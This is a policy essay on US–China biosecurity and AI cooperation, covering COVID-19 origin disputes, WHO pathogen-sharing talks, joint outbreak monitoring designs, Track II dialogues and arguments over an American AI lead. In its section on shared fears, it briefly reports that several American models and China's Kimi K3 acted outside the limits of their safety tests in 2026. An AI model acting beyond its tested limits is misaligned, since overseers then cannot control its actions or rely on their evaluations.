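China's government says that the search within China for the origins of COVID-19 is finished. In an April 2025 policy paper, it argued that the virus had arrived on frozen goods from abroad, and it has proposed investigating laboratories in other countries. When the WHO panel SAGO reported that June, China's National Health Commission rejected part of the assessment and complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025).

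The US government has hardened its position on the origin of COVID-19. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes research in Wuhan as "widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak". The agencies were divided in the latest assessment available. A January 2025 memo, which a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit, shows that the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural one (U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*). CBS News reported that the CIA had low confidence in its view, which it based on new analysis of old intelligence.

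In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declassified a 2020 assessment of the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It found that the institute had the skills and research programme that a leak of SARS-CoV-2 would have required, but did not conclude that one had happened (U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*). American intelligence agencies agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon.

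Both governments therefore speak with more certainty than their published evidence supports. Nobody has established when, where or how the first person caught the virus.

### Why suspicion discourages sharing

Early signs of a natural outbreak, an accident and an attack can look alike. In 1984 members of a religious sect in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed careless food handlers until the sect's leader accused his own followers a year later. In 1977 an influenza strain almost identical to one from around 1950 reappeared in China and the Soviet Union. Scientists still disagree about whether it escaped from a laboratory or came from a vaccine trial.

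AI can help to trace engineered organisms. In a public competition that began in 2020, the best programs identified which of more than 1,300 laboratories had designed a piece of DNA about four times in five. But they had trained on other DNA from the same laboratories, which would not be possible for a secret laboratory. Such programs would also be little help in tracing a natural virus that had been stored in a laboratory and escaped.

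A government at the centre of an outbreak may not know its cause. It risks blame if it releases data that point to one of its laboratories, and even data that do not can be used to accuse it. American intelligence analysts thought in 2021 that this partly explained China's behaviour. According to WHO's summary of their report, the Chinese government was unsure where an investigation would lead and resented other countries using the issue to put pressure on it.

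A government that fears false blame may withhold data even after a natural outbreak, so a refusal to share is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. Suppose a government would withhold data 90 percent of the time after a leak and 70 percent of the time after a natural outbreak. Someone who thought a leak 20 percent likely should raise that estimate only to 24 percent after a refusal. If governments withheld data after only 10 percent of natural outbreaks, the same refusal would raise the estimate to 69 percent. Routine sharing would help innocent governments clear themselves and make a refusal stronger evidence of a leak, but governments have to agree to it before they know what the data will show.

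### The WHO without the United States

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026. *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, from the US health department (HHS), blames the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence. The United States has ended its funding, recalled its staff and left the WHO's technical working groups. It says it will work directly with other countries.

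The WHO does not regard the United States' departure as legally settled, and its director general argues that members need not accept it until the country pays $260.6 million in dues, according to Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*. The United States also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025, and it is unclear how far it still considers itself bound by the older text. American officials can still warn the WHO of an outbreak, but regular contact between specialists has suffered.

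The loss of US funding also matters. 林 reported in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk that the WHO had cut its two-year budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion (*美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, 2026). In May 2025, China promised $500 million over five years, but 林 found no record of a payment 17 months later. Even if China pays in full, $100 million a year is about 15 percent of what the United States used to give. China now pays the most in compulsory dues, but its voluntary donations were still low in 2025 (The Star, *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?*, 2026).

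The WHO's remaining members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It cannot take effect until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products developed from them, as Reuters' *WHO Delays Pandemic Treaty Amid Pathogen Sharing Dispute* (2026) explains. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating drug companies would offer the WHO 20 percent of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, with at least half of that free.

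WHO member states missed the May 2026 deadline for the PABS negotiations. Developing countries want legally binding contracts, signed when someone obtains a pathogen or its sequence, according to Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*. In September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens, laboratories and databases the system should cover (Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Requiring database users to identify themselves would make the contracts easier to enforce and make it harder to collect data anonymously for training a dangerous AI design tool, but some scientists would lose the open access they have now.

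In November WHO members again promised to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). The British government told Parliament in June that it was "fully committed" to an annex and supported the extra time, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). China backed the agreement in 2025, and Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports that all members supported the extension. The United States is outside the talks. It also blocked a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness in autumn 2026, according to the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet (*United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026)). Even a finished agreement would not settle a dispute like the one over Wuhan, because it would give the WHO no power to inspect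 a laboratory.

### Four designs for joint monitoring

The United States, Britain and China could set up a smaller arrangement among themselves for sharing data on outbreaks and pathogens. The designs below differ mainly in how much each country would have to reveal.

| Design | What it reveals | Main weakness | Would Washington and Beijing accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared raw data | Sequences, samples and patient details, and perhaps gaps in defence | National data laws block much of it | Unlikely, except for pathogen sequences |
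| Shared alerts only | Place, date, symptoms and suspected cause | The sender chooses when to speak, and nobody can check | Probably |
| Parallel national systems with common standards | Methods and test scores | A good system can still stay silent | Probably, if each keeps its own results |
| Neutral third party | Whatever members agree to send | Members must trust the body | Possibly, if it only collects and passes on data |

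Sharing raw data would be the most useful, because foreign scientists could check claims for themselves. This has sometimes worked for influenza. Atlanta, Beijing and London each host a WHO centre that studies flu viruses, and in 2013 China published the sequences of a dangerous new bird flu, H7N9, on the day it reported the first human cases. But later in that epidemic, China withheld virus samples from American laboratories for over a year. Limits on exporting genetic material now make broad exchange even harder.

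Alerting other countries to an outbreak takes much less, and the health regulations already require it. A direct line between health agencies would still help now that the United States has left the WHO. The AI incident channel agreed in September is a poor substitute because an unexplained cluster of pneumonia would not count as an AI incident until somebody found a link to a model, which might take months.

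With parallel systems, each country would sample its own hospitals and sewage by the same methods. An outside laboratory could send all three the same coded samples, some containing a harmless virus, and compare their results. This would test whether a country could detect an outbreak, but not whether it would report one. Testing travellers abroad provides a partial check on reporting. When COVID-19 spread through China in December 2022, Italy tested passengers arriving from there and found known variants. Airports can also sequence genetic material in aircraft toilet waste. A government has less to gain from hiding an outbreak if it expects foreign airports to detect the virus.

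A neutral body would face the same suspicions that have damaged the WHO. Even SAGO, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of pathogens, faced them, although its members served as individuals. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors on its 2025 assessment of the origins of COVID-19, and another member resigned shortly before publication. The international network that detects nuclear tests is a better model. More than 300 stations around the world send measurements to Vienna, which passes them to member states and leaves it to them to accuse anyone of testing. The United States and China both take part, although neither has ratified the test ban treaty.

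A third party could also hold evidence without reading it. Every week, hospitals and high-containment laboratories would send it a digital fingerprint of their records, a short code that changes if anyone alters the records but reveals nothing about their contents. If an outbreak later raised questions, the government could release the records, and outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed them. The government could still refuse, and the method would not catch records that were false from the start. But an innocent government would have a way to defend itself that China lacked in 2020, and neither power would have to open a laboratory in advance.

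Alerts between health agencies and common standards for sewage and hospital testing are probably the easiest place to start. Neither slows AI development or exposes a military laboratory. The three countries could then share raw virus sequences for diseases that no one suspects of being man-made.

Britain has the skills to help set the standards. Its COVID-19 sequencing consortium, founded in March 2020, had produced roughly half of the virus genomes in the main international database by early 2021. That scale helped British scientists identify the faster-spreading Alpha variant in December 2020 and trace it to samples taken in September. Some hospitals now use metagenomic sequencing on patients with severe chest infections and can get a result the same day. But in spring 2022 the government ended its sewage monitoring for COVID-19, which had covered more than two thirds of England's population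 at its height.

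## Unofficial US–Chinese talks and the dispute over a wider agreement

In February 2026 an American and a Chinese organisation jointly called for mandatory screening of DNA orders, which their governments have never done together. The call came from Track II talks, in which experts and former officials from different countries meet without representing their governments. Analysts disagree about whether governments could turn such ideas into a formal agreement on AI and biological weapons.

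### How Track II talks work

In unofficial talks, a think tank or university on each side usually chooses the participants, who meet in private, often over several years. They can try out an idea without committing anyone to it, then brief officials at home. When serving officials attend, diplomats call the meeting Track 1.5. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one such meeting in Beijing in August that brought together Chinese government agencies and Americans from groups such as the Asia Society.

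Nothing said at a Track II meeting binds a government. At informal nuclear talks in March 2024, Chinese delegates told Americans that Beijing would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, according to Reuters' *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024). The assurance was useful evidence of Chinese thinking, but Beijing could ignore it in a crisis. A government can also end unofficial contact, as happened when the first Trump administration withdrew funding and those talks stopped for five years. Participants may not all endorse the results either. The non-profit INHR and the think tank CNAS run a dialogue whose working group on AI and biology met experts in Geneva and Shanghai during 2025. Its members took part as individuals, and the INHR/CNAS recommendations do not necessarily reflect all their views.

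Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University sees Track II as a supplement to diplomacy. Sun (2026) argues in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that scholars and retired officers can build a consensus that eventually supports official talks. They can also keep people in touch when official contact lapses. In July 2026, after official engagement on nuclear security had broken down, NTI and two Chinese organisations discussed the subject at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

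### The NTI–CACDA statement

NTI's partner in biosecurity is the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which has close links to China's foreign ministry. The two held a dialogue in Beijing in November 2025, according to NTI. Their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) followed in February, signed by Dai Huaicheng of CACDA and Jaime Yassif of NTI. It makes seven recommendations to "the international community". The table compares them with what governments had done by early December.

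| Recommendation | Official action |
|---|---|
| Make it a shared priority to stop non-state actors misusing biology | The published results of the September summit do not mention it |
| Join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those from AI | No joint US–Chinese assessment announced; a scientific advisory body is under discussion in Geneva |
| Invest in biosecurity innovation, including technical guardrails for AI used in biology | Each country works separately |
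| Pursue mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws | American rules for federally funded buyers from October 2027; wider Chinese duty unclear |
| Support experts in writing joint standards for overseeing research with both peaceful and harmful uses | No joint standards adopted |
| Develop national and international frameworks against mirror life, which nobody should create | No joint US–Chinese framework announced |
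| Keep training biosecurity leaders through exchanges, workshops and dialogues | Mostly left to unofficial groups |

Mirror life is the name for organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Nobody has made one, but some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise one.

The statement concerns only non-state actors, which probably explains why both organisations could sign it. It does not mention state weapons programmes, the BWC or verification, so neither organisation had to repeat or withdraw its country's accusations. It also sets no deadlines and omits open-weight models, which are the hardest to protect with the guardrails it recommends.

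### What the American and Chinese essays propose

Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Four participants, two from each delegation, later published essays on whether their countries could work together against misuse by non-state actors.

On the American side, Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* suggests three steps. Washington and Beijing could agree on safety guidelines for models, including limits on biological answers, so that attackers could not switch to the less restrictive country's models. They could share information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of the questions and answers. They could also set up hotlines, which would help if an attacker in one country tried to make the other look responsible. In biology, sharing information would be the hardest of the three steps, because the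 examples could themselves be instructions for causing harm.

His colleague Michael O'Hanlon agrees with these ideas but is less hopeful, because laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make other weapons easier to monitor. He supports screening the people who use DNA synthesis tools, as well as "societal verification" of leading scientists, which generally means relying on colleagues and citizens to report suspicious work. But he expects such measures to succeed only if the major powers stop deploying advanced technology against one another. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence.

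On the Chinese side, Qi Haotian accepts Chan's main argument and wants to start small. Each country could adopt similar guardrails on AI answers about chemistry and biology, while regulators exchange limited technical information and experts work through hypothetical scenarios. Qi adds that cooperation must not hold back development or widen the technology gap between countries. Zheng Lefeng doubts that a bilateral deal would be enough, because attackers could use the least regulated systems anywhere. Zheng wants the two powers to agree on red lines and then take them to the United Nations, and advises against "comprehensive technology denial".

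All four see a shared interest in stopping terrorists. The Chinese authors attach conditions that the Americans do not. US officials would probably read the remarks about denial and technology gaps as criticism of US chip controls.

It is hard to show that any of this influenced official policy. The September incident channel resembles Chan's hotline, but many people had proposed such a channel. The American screening policy resembles the fourth NTI–CACDA recommendation, but Trump had ordered that work six months before the experts met in Beijing. Before the May summit, NTI's chief executive argued that the presidents could reduce biological risks (Wormuth, in *NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*), but the White House fact sheet on the summit did not mention this. The clearest case of experts' work reaching an official negotiation is the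 Tianjin guidelines, but the American delegation asked to delete the reference to them.

### Incident deadlines and disease surveillance

Some proposals would add rules that the incident channel lacks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a common definition of a serious incident and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting one. The definition would include theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, loss of control and "failure of biological safeguards". The deadline matches the one in New York's AI law and the total time the International Health Regulations allow for assessing and reporting an outbreak.

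The biological part of the definition would need a threshold, as the incident channel does, and experts might take longer than three days to judge whether a model had given an attacker real help. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used ten real and constructed cases, including chemical and biological ones, to test eight criteria for escalating incidents. They found that common features of such criteria cause people to miss incidents systematically.

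GCSP also suggests special rules for models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and have abilities well beyond earlier models. These criteria would be a poor guide to biological risk. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training calculations as six times a model's active parameters times its training tokens. For DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3 × 10²⁴, a thirtieth of the lower figure. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and Dario Amodei said R1 had done worst in Anthropic's test of dangerous biological information.

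There is more agreement on testing models before release. GCSP cites a June 2026 executive order in which Trump told agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days' access to a new frontier model. The scheme centres on cybersecurity, so it may do little for biosecurity unless officials extend it.

In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) argues that the Cold War hotline is the wrong model for AI. A few states hold nuclear weapons, in known places and under chains of command, whereas AI models spread easily between companies and countries. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September. Yang wants an early-warning system, and notes that the new channel is, by several accounts, only an open line between Scott Bessent and the Chinese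 vice-premier, He Lifeng.

Disease surveillance can work with incomplete reports from many places, but it needs some compulsory reporting to check the rest. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues compared self-driving car incidents in a public database with the reports that California requires from companies. Agreement was barely better than chance (0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although experts reading the same data noticed changes that the statistics missed. An AI warning system that relied on news reports might do no better with biology, where companies have more reason to keep quiet.

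The comparison with disease also fails for private use of open-weight models. Sewage tests can reveal an outbreak that a government has not reported, but no comparable test reveals someone running a downloaded model at home.

In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith proposes that American intelligence agencies monitor open-source forums and the dark web for groups adapting models to dangerous biology, and leaves open the possibility of exchanging findings with China. This monitoring could identify people whom company records miss. But sharing the findings would show Beijing which forums the agencies can see into, so they would probably share names of dangerous models more readily than names of users.

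### Lewis's case against an agreement

News that American researchers had used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria led to more calls for a treaty. Writing soon afterwards for the Center for European Policy Analysis, in August 2026, James Lewis argued that people making such calls overlook how governments reach agreements. He says the parties must share a sense of danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, and must agree to act on it. He also thinks there must be few parties, because every extra government makes agreement harder.

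Lewis doubts that these conditions hold. China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and China appears to think it can manage them without pausing development. It might also use talks to slow the Americans. Lewis says that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Biology adds a further problem, because the same equipment can make beer or weapons. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan after misreading satellite images and soil samples. Lewis also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not remove the danger of infecting one's own side. He would rather ask what existing agreements such as the BWC need.

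The Biological Weapons Convention fits the first condition poorly. Governments agreed on it in 1972 without a biological equivalent of the Cuban crisis, largely because the nuclear powers thought they could do without biological weapons. A weapon's low military value can therefore motivate an agreement in place of fear. But the convention had no inspections and the Soviet Union broke it almost at once, which also supports Lewis's doubts about what a treaty would achieve.

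Some evidence suggests that the United States and China now share fears about AI. Analysts quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* said that Trump and Xi both worry about AI helping people design bioweapons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese authorities now treat AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics, and already require some incident reporting. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* notes that American models and China's Kimi K3 all acted outside the limits of safety tests in 2026. However, those failures mostly involved computer security. COVID-19, a biological disaster that both countries suffered, left them blaming each other.

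Lewis's view of the second condition is now partly out of date, because China agreed to the SI Dialogue and the incident channel less than four weeks after his article appeared. Just before that summit, he and his colleagues had forecast "little agreement" (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*). This was about right, since neither government promised to restrain its companies. But an agreement need not include a pause. Both countries could agree on DNA screening and warnings about terrorists without slowing their AI development.

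The suspicion that China would use talks to slow the United States is strongest for limits on AI training. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else while it is behind. A threshold based on computing power would cover more American models than Chinese ones, because Chinese developers have fewer chips. Requiring DNA suppliers in both countries to check their customers would give neither country a comparable advantage.

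Lewis is probably right that talks should begin with few participants, but a small group can let others in later. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1971, before most countries joined. Zheng's point about the least regulated system shows why the group would have to grow. However, not all Chinese scholars want a single set of rules. One at Tsinghua called a unified framework for AI risk "neither achievable nor necessary" in an article carried by the Philippine Daily Inquirer.

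Lewis's claim that biological weapons are easy to make and hard to use needs the most correction. Most of the beginners in the Boston trial could not complete even the harmless core tasks, and Aum Shinrikyo failed despite having trained scientists. A group that wants an epidemic may not care whether the disease spreads to its own members. Lewis also writes that nobody has used such weapons except in a salad bar and a subway car, which leaves out Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

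AI might also change whether states want biological weapons. A paper from NTI (2025) argues that more precise engineering could make pathogens easier to control and therefore more attractive as weapons. CNAS (2024) called such abilities speculative, but thought they would greatly change states' incentives if they became real. No public evidence shows that anyone can build a contagious weapon that reliably spares its owner, so Lewis's premise still holds for most states, though it is much less reassuring about terrorists.

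His point about equipment with both peaceful and military uses is the most convincing. It is a strong argument against a treaty that tries to verify what every laboratory is doing, but a much weaker one against checks on rare, specific things, such as an order for smallpox genes. Other sceptics leave room for modest steps. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, calls a deal "extremely unlikely" now but thinks Washington can improve the odds (Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*). In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want officials to work towards a common understanding before they negotiate anything. Prescott (2026) is less patient, and warns in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the September summit may come to look like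 "a fatal blunder" because the leaders preferred ceremony to action.

### Could an American lead make China fear a weapons programme?

Nathan Paxton of NTI raised a different concern in a piece published during the September summit. He argues that a state wants biological weapons for a larger purpose, such as security or prestige, so its intentions change with its strategic situation. Outsiders cannot infer those intentions from its equipment, so they have to guess. Robert Jervis's work suggests that leaders usually assume the worst and let suspicion in one area spread to others.

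Paxton applies this to AI. Prominent Americans say their country must keep its advantage and lock China out, and some of them also say the technology has a 10 to 25 percent chance of ending humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both claims may see a threat, even if the US government tries to reassure them. They might then think it more likely that the United States also wants biological weapons, and respond in a way that alarms Americans. Paxton says this could happen if the United States seeks superiority without proper safeguards, but does not claim that it has.

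History makes the argument plausible. The United States really had renounced biological weapons, but general hostility made this hard to believe. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet Biopreparat organisation, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was hiding a weapons programme. He began to doubt this after visiting American sites in 1991.

There is less evidence about China today. One Chinese security analyst reacted to Claude Mythos Preview by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The remark shows alarm about American AI, but it was about hacking. China's accusations about Fort Detrick and laboratories in Ukraine are older than the current race, so AI cannot have caused them. The State Department has cited the Chinese military's use of AI in its concerns about Chinese biological work, which is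 the best evidence that AI can add to such suspicions. Paxton's argument would be stronger if Chinese officials began to cite American AI in the same way.

### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It says authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for repression and war, and that whoever builds the best systems will shape the rules for them. It also argues for a lead on safety grounds, because when rivals are close, companies release models without careful testing and governments avoid rules that might slow them down. A company 18 months ahead could spend three more months on testing and still be 15 months ahead, while one with today's average lead of seven months would have four left.

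Amodei combined this with a call to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, democracies would agree on standards and limits on the pace of development, and they would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments if they could verify compliance. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomed the incident channel but favored keeping the export controls. It also called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

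Anthropic supports its claim about safety by noting that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results on biological, chemical or nuclear risks. This suggests that Chinese companies were less open, though a company can run tests without publishing them. The count also predates DeepSeek's new policy on severe risks.

It is less clear whether a longer lead would reduce biological risk. A longer lead would give defenders more time before an open-weight model caught up with the leading models. But the chip controls meant to lengthen the lead may encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models with cyber abilities like those of Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release. Anthropic and OpenAI announced slowdowns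 in September, when the lead was months rather than years. If those slowdowns last, they will be evidence against the idea that restraint requires a much longer lead.

Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but finds Amodei's account of the danger "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Paxton asks the same question, and Amodei gives little indication in either of his essays of how he would reassure Beijing about biological weapons.

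The two camps also disagree about when talks work. Anthropic says prospects are best when the United States is far ahead. *Before parity*, an essay in China Books Review, argues from nuclear history that serious talks on control will have to wait until China has comparable abilities. That history fits neither view completely. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control. In 1963, with the United States still well ahead, the two countries agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. They did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. If AI follows the same pattern, the American lead need not prevent an agreement on warnings or DNA screening, but China is unlikely to accept limits on its models while it is behind.

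A country can keep a lead in AI and still be open about biology. The United States could keep its chip controls and invite Chinese scientists to tour a biodefence laboratory, as France and Germany have done for experts from other countries. Alibek had spent years making weapons, and his visit changed his mind without requiring either government to give up an advantage.
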